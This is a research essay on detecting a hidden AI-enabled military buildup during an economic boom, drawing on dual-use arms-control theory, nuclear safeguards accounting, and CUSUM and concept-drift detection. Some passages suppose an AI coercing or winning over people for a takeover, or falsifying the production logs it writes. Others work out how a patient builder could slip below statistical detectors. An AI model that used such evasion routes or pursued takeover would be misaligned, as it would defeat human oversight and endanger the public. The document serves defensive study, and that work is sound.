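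Regulation is harder to model. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth from AI, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out, though an obstacle could still make such growth unlikely. Binder thinks regulation will slow the boom but not prevent it. A state that banned the robots would see its neighbor get rich, and if the United States abstained while China did not, China would end up with a vastly larger industrial base.

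Binder's argument is about whether every government could hold out against adopting AI forever, but defenders also need to know where and when growth will happen. If only a few permissive countries boomed, only they would offer much cover for a military buildup. Binder calls a few years' delay in adopting AI "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over when capable AI will arrive. Those years would matter a great deal, though, to someone trying to set up inspections before the factories multiply.

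### How long AI would need people

An AI system would need every link in this chain to operate entirely without humans. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that forecasters watch for a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Such systems would have to run power stations, repair robots, mine quartz and turn it into chips.

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might no longer need humans in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

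Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee doubts their hands and, above all, their durability, since a robot whose elbow motor fails every week can't replace a worker. He says Starship's delivery robots already worked well on a university campus six years before the interview, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, although he knows of no major hardware breakthrough they needed.

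Lee's other example is chip plants. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much of what the staff know is not written down. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could rediscover it by trial and error.

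Binder's model hardly addresses this dispute. Data centers take up only 0.5 percent of output in his fastest-growing economy, and making both robots and computing ten times as costly raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's operating hours. But the price of chips does not measure how long it takes to learn to make them, and although the third part of the series adds time for starting up new chip plants, it adds none for recovering lost expertise.

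AI might need far fewer people long before it could do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of human workers, and she would like someone to map who they are and track the number over time. Once the number fell to thousands, she says, a takeover might need only a small group of people whom the AI had coerced or won over. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low soon, because if a resource comes from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the 1 percent of the work that robots can't.

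The same number is also a rough count of possible witnesses. A military buildup that relied on millions of people would be very hard to keep secret, even if each knew only a little, while the organizers of one that relied on a few hundred could choose them carefully. Defenders would therefore learn something from Cotra's map even if complete self-sufficiency were fifty years away.

### Possible growth and actual growth

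The Von Neumann rate is a maximum. It shows that today's machines could reproduce themselves about once a year if they could run without people. The calculation doesn't predict when AI will be able to run them, and it assumes that their owners will keep wanting more machines. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a forum, comments that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood."

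Binder would probably accept part of this. He writes that current systems are not close to doing everything a human worker can, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He objects to economists who predict slow growth without admitting that they are predicting incomplete automation.

Evidence on how soon AI might reach that point is mixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI is speeding up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more researchers or computers. In their model, this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents launched, and that this figure is rising. They also warn that political and regulatory constraints could substantially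 slow the use of AI even after the technical conditions are met.

Present growth in robots is also a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could grow. The stock of industrial robots is doubling far more slowly than in the models, but today's factories still have human workers. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post that compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, argues that a current growth rate is very weak evidence of how fast growth can continue after another tenfold increase. This applies to both the slow growth in industrial robots and the fast growth in data centers.

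Checking for growth above the maximum would be an unreliable way to detect a military buildup. A single industry can exceed the maximum for innocent reasons, as shipments of humanoid robots already do because they started from almost nothing. A weapons program could also go undetected, since in an economy that doubled every three years it would leave total growth well below the maximum.

### The share that a hidden force would take

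Suppose a force large enough to seize power costs 1 percent of today's annual output. For the United States, that is roughly $340 billion, enough to buy about 11 million robots at $30,000 each. If output doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and a builder would have to divert only about 0.03 percent of a year's output to pay for the same force.

Growth would probably be slower than annual doubling in the early years. If all output grew as electricity does in Binder's changeover model, it would reach about 2.8 times today's level after five years, and the force would cost 0.35 percent of output. That is still much less than its share today, but more than ten times its share under annual doubling.

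A more serious problem is that the calculation holds the defenders' forces fixed while everything else grows. Suppose the defenders spend 2 percent of output on their armed forces, and a challenger needs half as much, or 1 percent of output, to win. If output doubles every year for five years and the defenders keep spending 2 percent, their budget grows 32-fold. The challenger then needs a force 32 times as large, which still costs 1 percent of output.

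The share of output a secret challenger must divert falls only if output grows faster than the force needed. If output doubles every year and the force needed doubles every two years, the share drops from 1 percent to about 0.18 percent in five years. In an arms race, the force needed could grow faster than output, and the challenger would then have to divert a larger share each year.

Whether the condition holds depends on what the force has to do. A force meant to defeat an army must keep up with that army, but one meant to kill or capture a few hundred officials has a target that does not grow with the economy. The officials could, however, add guards and defensive drones. The tiny drones in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenario are meant for targeting officials, and a boom would make them cheaper relative to everything else.

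Defenders may also fall behind because they see no reason to arm. Legislatures rarely raise military spending in proportion to economic growth unless something frightens them, so secrecy helps keep defending forces small enough for the buildup to succeed. If states were openly rivals, each would keep expanding its forces, and a third party would have more to overcome.

A builder could instead try to outgrow the defenders. Binder imagines two countries of equal size, where one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the output of the second. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

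At Binder's growth rates, a company or faction that began with 1 percent of its country's economy and reinvested everything, while everyone else reinvested half, would own 10 percent after about six years. By then it would be one of the most conspicuous organizations in the country, and would have to hide what its factories were for or who controlled them.

A force of eleven million robots needs the same floor space and charging points in a large economy as in a small one, even when its share of output falls. Whether its cost would go unnoticed in the national accounts depends partly on how erratic the growth figures are. A satellite would photograph the same warehouses in either case, but in the larger economy many more warehouses would surround them, and an analyst would have to know what distinguished the ones housing the robots.

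## Theory of telling military from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology explain much of why states manage to limit some weapons by treaty and not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high for a battleship, which an analyst can recognize in a photograph, and low for a delivery robot, which an engineer could take apart without learning whether an army plans to use it. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and so how much an inspection would reveal beyond what the inspectors need to check.

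A treaty inspector has much the same problem as a defender watching for a secret buildup. Both see a machine or a factory and have to judge what it is for.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how easily a technology's military uses can be told from its civilian ones. The first is physical properties. Warships carry heavy guns and armor that freighters lack, whereas some biological agents have both peaceful and military uses and are too small to see. The second is the development pathway, meaning the equipment and methods used to make the technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a civilian program covers most of the route to a weapon. The third is deployment patterns, or where and how owners use the technology. By the 1970s, Soviet nuclear missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites,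 while space rockets stood on open launch pads. The fourth is how quickly the technology can be converted between civilian and military use. Someone can turn a pickup truck into a fighting vehicle by bolting a machine gun to its bed, and turn it back by removing the gun.

Integration depends on a technology's pervasiveness (the range and depth of its uses) and its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). A low marginal cost helps a technology spread.

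Low distinguishability raises the amount of monitoring needed, because inspectors have to go inside to check when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike from outside. High integration makes each visit more revealing. In Vaynman and Volpe's example of a limit on armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that none was secretly building armed ones. While there, they could learn how many military drones the country could make in a war and which factories to bomb first, and they might copy the design of a valuable power system. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power station learn a lot about the country's nuclear program but very little about its army.

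Integration is mainly a problem between rival states. A government that suspects one of its own companies can send in inspectors without revealing anything to a foreign enemy, although the company may fear for its trade secrets. The inspectors still have to tell military technology from civilian technology, so low distinguishability would help a company or a faction hide a buildup about as much as it helps a state.

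### The record of 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and arrived at 24. They wrote a case study of each, rated its distinguishability and integration as high or low, and examined whether states had tried to limit it and what hindered those attempts. They counted five technologies twice because these had changed so much over time, which makes 29 cases.

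| | Niche use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. The technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States often agree, with restricted inspections or none. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States sometimes agree, and may accept intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. States almost never agree. |

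Rockets show how much it can matter when military and civilian technology become easier to tell apart. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks that produced the first limits on long-range missiles. Reconnaissance satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed enough to solve the problem of telling them apart.

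Warships are widely used but easy to recognize. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections, because each country's intelligence agencies could see what the others were building in their shipyards. Nuclear technology is less widely used, but it is harder to tell whether it is military or civilian. Inspectors usually have to enter an enrichment plant to establish what it is making. States accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because a visit revealed little outside the nuclear program.

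Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". The only agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance. Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to maneuver and dock with one another, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much.

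Bad relations between the superpowers alone could explain those failures. But the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 and another on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons got nowhere. That comparison is probably better evidence for the theory than the overall tally.

### How far the record can be trusted

The sample is small, with 29 cases spread over four cells and only two in one of them. Vaynman and Volpe count several cases, such as airships and torpedoes, as neutral because the victors in a war imposed the limits. The ratings also involve judgment, because a rater must decide which of the four attributes matters most when they would lead to different ratings. Vaynman and Volpe both proposed the theory and rated the cases.

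Some of the evidence comes from officials explaining why they would not sign a treaty. A government that wanted anti-satellite weapons would have had good reason to call a ban unverifiable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes this tactic, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. This was physically possible, but the opponents assumed the conditions that made it easiest and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

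Vaynman and Volpe hold political causes constant, so their theory describes the effect of technology when everything else is equal. A failed treaty does not show that nobody could detect the weapons, because defenders may see a buildup and still fail to agree on limiting it.

The largest gap, for the question of a hidden buildup, is in the choice of technologies. All 24 are weapons or platforms for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe leave out components, energy and the means of production, which are most of what someone building up in secret would accumulate. In a quick trial, they rated semiconductors, electricity, industrial manufacturing and high-performance computers as widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian. They excluded these four because states had seldom wanted to limit such things, so the absence of treaties would have made the theory look better than it deserved. The ratings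 still suggest that a defender would have more trouble with factories than with the weapons they produce.

### Making peaceful use visible

Owners can sometimes make it easier to tell whether their technology is military or civilian. In earlier work on 3D printing in nuclear programs, Volpe argued that a new technology can help honest states prove their honesty. This works when a state seeking weapons could not behave the same way without setting back its weapons program. For example, a country that wants only electricity gives up little by relying on foreign suppliers for its fuel and letting inspectors in, while a country that wants a bomb would have to give up its best route to one.

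3D printing could make military production either harder or easier to tell from civilian production. A printer makes whatever its digital file describes, so a visitor sees fewer of the molds and special tools that would reveal a plant's product. But manufacturers already build sensors into some printers and collect the data for business reasons. That data could show what a plant normally makes, so a hidden weapons program would have to fake a convincing record. Volpe offered this as theory and had little evidence yet from real nuclear programs.

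An automated robot factory would also keep detailed records, and an honest owner could easily share some of them. An owner who declared 50,000 delivery robots but made 60,000 would have to falsify the production logs and make the parts orders and power bills match them. If the AI running the plant were behind the secret buildup, it would be writing the logs, so records from suppliers and the power company would be better evidence.

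### Robots, drones, ships, power plants and data centers

Drones are already in the dead zone. Before 2006, there were few civilian drones, and a long-range aircraft such as the American Predator was plainly military. That year, the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone license, and by 2019 it had issued more than 1.1 million. The same basic drone can now deliver relief supplies or, with a few modifications, munitions, though some large military models are still easy to recognize. A 1987 export-control agreement still covers drones above a certain range and payload, but by 2012 only 7 percent of the world's drone systems fell under it.

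Merchant ships count as a widely used technology whose civilian and military versions are easy to tell apart, but this rating compares freighters with warships. Navies also need ships to carry troops and fuel, and a freighter can do this without looking any different. Vaynman and Volpe note that China has recently used civilian vessels for apparently military purposes. A shipyard that builds both freighters and warships is also harder to classify as military or civilian than either ship is.

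Military and civilian humanoid robots are hard to tell apart, but the technology is still niche, which puts it in the same cell as nuclear technology. Military and civilian development overlap almost completely. The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how robots boxed and danced at public games in China in August. Two days after the games ended, the Chinese army's newspaper called for researchers to move such technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster. In the United States, the company Foundation has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers, according to Tangermann's *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026). TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) covers a model with armor, which ordinary civilian work doesn't require. Armor is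 easy to see, but an owner might be able to add it at the last minute.

Armies do not yet depend on humanoids, so inspectors in a humanoid factory would learn little about a country's other forces. Such inspections would probably be easier to negotiate now than after armies have bought humanoids in large numbers. But a hidden force might use other machines. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues from experience in Ukraine that wheeled robots have decisive advantages over humanoids in cost, endurance and survivability. Wheeled robots also have many more civilian uses, which puts them closer to the dead zone.

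Power plants fit the trial rating for electricity because military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and are used everywhere. The same gas turbine can supply a hospital or a missile factory without any change. Dasdan (2026) adds in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that an owner could attribute heavy consumption to cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing or cloud services. Power consumption helps a defender mainly by showing that something large is running at a particular place. Nuclear power stations are an exception because inspectors can account for their fuel.

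Data centers are easy to identify, but it is hard to tell what their chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that patterns in power use may reveal whether a site is developing AI or running it for users, but armies and companies do both. Armed forces also rely on commercial cloud computing, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out. Russia and Ukraine have each attacked data centers and defended the attacks as lawful, a position that *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines. On this evidence, data centers belong in the dead zone.

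### How a boom could move a technology into the dead zone

Three of the five technologies that changed cells moved into the dead zone. Military and civilian uses of biotechnology were already hard to tell apart, and the technology then came into wider use. Drones were already common in armies when similar-looking civilian models appeared. Space technology became harder to distinguish and more widely used at the same time.

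In an AI boom, humanoid robots could follow the same path as biotechnology. As they got cheaper, warehouses, hospitals and armies would all buy them. An inspection that now reveals little would then reveal how a country runs much of its economy and supplies its troops.

A boom could also shorten the time it takes to convert a civilian factory to weapons production. A factory full of specialized machines has to replace many of them to make something else, while one staffed by general-purpose robots might need only new instructions and a few new tools. A defender who visits every six months will catch a conversion that takes a year, but a plant converted in a week could make weapons for months before the next visit. Converting a robot already in a customer's warehouse might take only a software update, which photographs would not show.

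Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart, as happened with rifles after 1840 and rockets around 1970, because armies needed things that civilians did not. Combat robots may likewise need armor and jam-resistant radios. A builder could leave these out to preserve the disguise, but would then have a weaker force. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same tradeoff for warships, which fought worse after being modified to look like merchant vessels. If disguised robots were half as effective, the builder might need about twice as many, and would have to hide the additional robots too.

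### The dispute over AI itself

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. Any sign of military purpose would probably lie deep in a system's code, and states would refuse to show that code because the same AI would run many of their other weapons and products. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such technology instead of limiting what they own. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Such rules would be little help against a buildup meant to seize power.

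Dasdan calls military and civilian AI inseparable because both use the same models, training methods and hardware. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and considers this inseparability the most important barrier to controlling AI, because restricting military AI would also restrict civilian AI. Dasdan says the comparison is a qualitative judgment.

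*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) agrees about AI in general but makes an exception for a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centers and recognizable AI chips, so it would stand out from most civilian work. Nothing else in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded, so inspectors would learn little about anything else, especially if the state kept its training computers apart from those that run military AI. The paper concedes that control would get harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

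A criterion based on size can separate very large projects from ordinary ones, but not military projects from commercial ones. Commercial companies now build enormous data centers to train AI for paying customers. A state could have one of these companies develop superintelligence for it, and the site, chips and power bill would look the same. Size would be enough only if the rule banned everyone from building superintelligence, because then it wouldn't matter who the customer was.

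Daley takes a position between the two camps. A large training cluster is visible, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. A monitor who checks one training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilize its computing power. Better analysis tools could make agreement harder, because a rival could infer more from the same data and the inspected state would respond by sharing less. Daley proposes monitoring that reports whether a state is complying and reveals nothing else that matters, but says that whether this could work against a state remains conjecture.

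Katzke and Futerman respond to such doubts by arguing that checks can be far from perfect and still be good enough. In their view, each side would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it believed the other was racing. How confident a state must be that the other side is complying depends on the stakes. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other side is complying is above about 11 percent. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would make holding back alone a disaster. If that outcome is worth −50, the chance of compliance must be above about 86 percent.

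Even a reliable way to detect superintelligence projects could miss some hidden buildups. Someone who could assemble a robot force with AI already on the market would not need a giant training run, so defenders would have to find the evidence in factories and warehouses.

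## Statistical detection when the baseline is growing

Much of what defenders could learn about factories and warehouses would be numbers, such as motors shipped, power used or robots declared. To judge whether one of these numbers has changed suspiciously, an analyst needs a model of what to expect. Suppose the model predicts that a country's motor shipments will grow by 2 percent a month. If they grow by 2.6 percent, the *residual*, the observed value minus the expected one, is 0.6 percentage points. The analyst investigates if the residual exceeds a threshold.

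A lower threshold catches more diversions but causes more false alarms. Suppose that ordinary variation in monthly growth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that a builder's orders for a secret stockpile add 0.5 points. A threshold of 0.6 points produces a false alarm about every 44 months and gives the analyst a 37 percent chance of noticing the diversion in any one month. A threshold of 0.9 points produces a false alarm about once in 60 years but reduces the monthly chance of detection to 9 percent.

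### Adding up weak evidence

The analyst can do better by combining several months. The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total *S* of the evidence for a shift of size *d*:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + residual − *d*/2)

For a shift of 0.5 points, the total *S* tends to fall by 0.25 points in an ordinary month and rise by 0.25 in a month with diversion. It never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset the increases from a later diversion. The analyst investigates when *S* passes a threshold. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

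The average delay before CUSUM detects a shift is approximately

delay ≈ ln(*A*) / *D*, where *D* = *d*² / (2*s*²)

Here *A* is the average time between false alarms and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to errors by language models, explains that each observation supplies *D* units of evidence on average, and that keeping false alarms as rare as one in *A* observations requires ln(*A*) units before the test raises an alarm.

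If the analyst accepts one false alarm per 120 months, ln(*A*) is 4.8. Raising the noise from 0.3 points to 1 point then cuts *D* from 1.39 to 0.125 and lengthens the delay from a little over 3 months to about 38 months.

The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and one every ten years is not rare enough when the noise is high. A finer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund puts the second delay at about 16 months. The table compares the two approximations and shows the size of the secret stockpile when the alarm comes. The stockpile grows faster and faster because the builder's orders make up 0.5 percent of shipments in the first month, 1 percent in the second, and so on.

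| Noise (points) | Delay by the formula (months) | Delay by the finer approximation (months) | Stockpile by then (percent of one month's shipments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 16 | 68 |

When the noise roughly triples, the builder accumulates more than twenty times as much before the alarm. If the buildup takes 24 months, an average detection delay of 16 months leaves eight months of warning, and less when detection takes longer than average.

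Both approximations assume that noise is independent from month to month, which isn't true of real shipments. A shortage of magnets might hold shipments down for half a year, and the catch-up afterward would push the residuals up for several months in a row, much as a diversion would. To keep false alarms rare, an analyst would have to raise the threshold and wait longer to detect a real diversion.

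They also assume the analyst knows the baseline. CUSUM detects a change in growth, whatever the cause. If honest growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent a month, CUSUM raises the alarm as quickly as it would for the diversion. Changes in honest growth can be much larger than that. The 44 percent rise in robot installations in China's metal and machinery industry averages about 3 percent a month, six times the diversion in the example.

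A patient builder could also stop increasing its share of shipments once it reaches 3 percent, which takes six months at this rate. Growth then returns to 2 percent and the residual disappears, although the diversion continues. With noise of 1 point, the analyst would probably miss the extra growth during those six months. The diversion would still show in the level of shipments, but to detect it there the analyst needs a forecast of that level, which in a boom gets less certain every month.

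### Plutonium accounting and the size of the flow

Some of the noise comes from measurement, and even a small percentage error in a large flow is a large quantity. Nuclear inspectors have this problem at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and recover the plutonium. For each period, they add the plutonium that came in to the amount present at the start, then subtract what went out and what remains at the end. The result is called "material unaccounted for." In a plant that handles liquids and powders, it is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything.

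The Carnegie Endowment (2004) reported that the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan could recover up to 8 metric tons of plutonium a year from 800 tons of fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, expects a 1 percent error in accounting for the plutonium at such a plant, or 80 kilograms a year at full capacity. The agency treats 8 kilograms as the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, so the error is ten times the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

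These figures are for a plant at full capacity, which Rokkasho has not yet reached. Its owners have repeatedly postponed its completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). SRS Watch (2023) reports that Japanese utilities expect 6.6 tons of plutonium a year. That amount would lower the error to 66 kilograms.

However, 1 percent is only one standard deviation, and inspectors can be confident about a loss only when it is considerably larger. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT that puts the detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kilograms a year, enough for more than 30 bombs. Miller multiplied the standard deviation by 3.29. Setting the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations above zero limits false alarms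 to 5 percent, and a loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations for inspectors to catch it 95 percent of the time.

Whether error grows in proportion to throughput depends on its source. If a plant weighs a hundred batches and each weighing has its own random error, many of the errors cancel, and the total error is only ten times that of one batch. If the scale reads 1 percent low, the errors all add up, and the total is a hundred times that of one batch. Counting robots would involve both kinds of error. Random miscounts at thousands of factories would largely cancel, so the 1 percent error imagined earlier for the zones in *AI 2040* would more likely come from something that shifts every count in the same direction, such as a loose definition of "robot."

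Some discrepancies have been larger than the expected 1 percent. Lyman reports that in 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative difference of 206 kilograms at its older Tokai reprocessing plant, nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant had handled. Officials later revised this to 59 kilograms and attributed the rest to waste and radioactive decay. At a fuel factory on the same site, 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994, and much of it was powder stuck in the equipment. After the discrepancy became public, the operator spent more than two years and $100 million reducing it to under 10 kilograms.

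Accounting does sometimes find real losses. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a pipe leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, releasing liquid that contained an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. The staff who kept the plutonium accounts found the first sign in March 2005. Several of the safety instruments were broken. Four years earlier, British and European officials had described the plant's system for tracking material in near real time as "fully operational." The case is encouraging for accounting, but the lost plutonium was enough for more than 20 bombs, and nobody was trying to hide the loss.

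Safeguards experts responded to these limits by checking more often and by measuring more than the totals. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that an expert forum on large reprocessing plants concluded that the available measurements could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material in time. Inspectors therefore based their approach at Rokkasho on instruments that continuously follow the material through the plant. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 surveillance cameras and an on-site laboratory for the inspectors' samples. Inspectors also check samples of the material in process about every ten days. The plant's sampling system can draw from only a few vessels at once, so a single monthly check could not cover enough of them. More frequent checks need fewer samples each.

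CUSUM can also be applied directly to the balances, as *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues, 2015) does in a computer model of a reprocessing plant. Each period's unaccounted material, minus a small allowance, is added to the running total. Instruments that measure weight or volume can have errors of 0.1 percent or less, and the plant could calculate simpler balances from these measurements every day or even every hour. But a thief who replaced the plutonium solution with an equal volume of something else would not change the balance, so the plant would also need instruments that identify the chemicals, and it would still miss very slow losses.

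Unlike Rokkasho's operator, the owner of a hidden robot factory would be trying to deceive the inspectors. Lyman notes that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards called the operator's full cooperation the most important factor in the safeguards' success. He expects that even the most advanced system would probably fail without it. Cipiti and colleagues designed their method for domestic regulators, partly because international inspectors may struggle to confirm that a plant's monitoring data are authentic.

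### Detectors that relearn what is normal

In a boom, last year's baseline soon goes out of date, so the analyst has to keep updating it. Machine-learning researchers call a change in what is normal *concept drift*. Updating the baseline can keep a detector accurate despite drift, but it can also cause the detector to classify a diversion as normal.

Suppose the analyst expects each month's growth in motor shipments to equal the average of the previous twelve months. In the first month of diversion, the residual rises by 0.5 points. It then shrinks each month as more months of diversion enter the baseline, and after a year it is back to zero. Over that year, the diversion raises the CUSUM total by at most about 0.9 points. With noise of 0.3 points, the alarm threshold is about 0.6, so this is enough to trigger an alarm. With noise of 1 point, the threshold is about 4.7, and the analyst will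 probably miss the diversion however long it lasts.

A builder who introduced the extra growth gradually over a year would be even harder to detect. The residual would peak at about 0.27 points, barely above the 0.25 that CUSUM subtracts, so the running total would hardly rise.

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar effect experimentally. A program classified incoming data and continually retrained itself, while a separate CUSUM-type monitor tracked its errors. The monitor detected none of the 1,080 shifts in simulated financial data, but it detected 913 when paired with a version of the program that did not adapt to shifts. The adapting program corrected its errors so quickly that the monitor never accumulated enough evidence to signal a shift.

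Larger shifts were sometimes harder to detect because the program adapted to them faster. At one threshold, the monitor missed 8 percent of shifts that raised the program's error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96 percent of those that raised it by 50 points. On noisier, real sensor data, the monitor raised 86 alarms for a single true change, compared with 7 for a simpler program that did not adapt.

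A monitor that compared the average of recent data with that of older data caught 1,063 of the 1,080 shifts even while the program kept relearning. Turning relearning off also made the program less accurate, by about 24 percentage points after the most severe shift in another test. But these shifts were fairly quick. The simulated financial changes took at most an eighth of each data stream, whereas a builder might spread a diversion over most of the period the analyst can see.

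Slow changes are generally harder to detect. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) finds that even the best detectors it tests do notably worse when drift is gradual, and *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) finds the same pattern for detectors generally.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied gradual drift with four simulated robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and detectors compared its errors with those from the first 300 steps of a run. Hong then added a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings. When the error grew slower than a certain rate, the detectors almost never noticed it, and above that rate they almost always did. The critical rate varied about tenfold with the detector's settings. The detectors missed slow drift because it stayed within the ordinary noise,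 not because the baseline adapted to it, since the baseline was fixed.

For one of the robots, a two-legged walker, the detectors raised false alarms in 12 to 44 percent of runs with almost no drift. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but did not help the detectors catch slower drift, which suggests that better forecasts alone may not expose a slow buildup. The detectors also missed an error that swung back and forth, but this matters less, because a builder who returned in one month what it had taken in another would accumulate nothing. The result for the one-legged hopper is more worrying. At one rate of drift, it fell over after 25 steps on average, before any detector had raised an alarm. A fast buildup might likewise finish before a monthly statistic had changed enough to notice.

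Detectors also differ in how often they raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) checked several of them daily and counted the alarms over 30 days without any drift. One detector had few false alarms and caught large changes on up to 90 percent of the days they were present. Another had even fewer false alarms but detected almost nothing. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) finds that existing detectors often mistake ordinary transitions for anomalies, which is a serious weakness when an economy is going through many transitions.

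One partial remedy is to keep an old baseline alongside the updated one. The gap between them would widen in any boom, so it would not by itself prove a military buildup. But an analyst could check which customers accounted for the gap and whether they were using what they had bought.

### False alarms when builders are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough. Suppose ten of 10,000 machinery plants secretly supply a buildup, and a yearly check catches 95 percent of those plants but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, the same rates as in Miller's calculation. The check would flag nine or ten plants that supply the buildup and about 500 that don't, so only about 2 percent of the alarms would be real.

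Growth raises the share of alarms that are false, even if the detector works as well as before. If the boom multiplied the number of plants by ten and the number involved in the buildup stayed at ten, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

The analyst could raise the threshold until only 0.1 percent of innocent plants triggered an alarm. Among the original 10,000 plants, that would produce about ten false alarms a year. But if the measurements were no more accurate than before, the detection rate would fall from 95 to about 58 percent, so the analyst would miss about four of the ten guilty plants.

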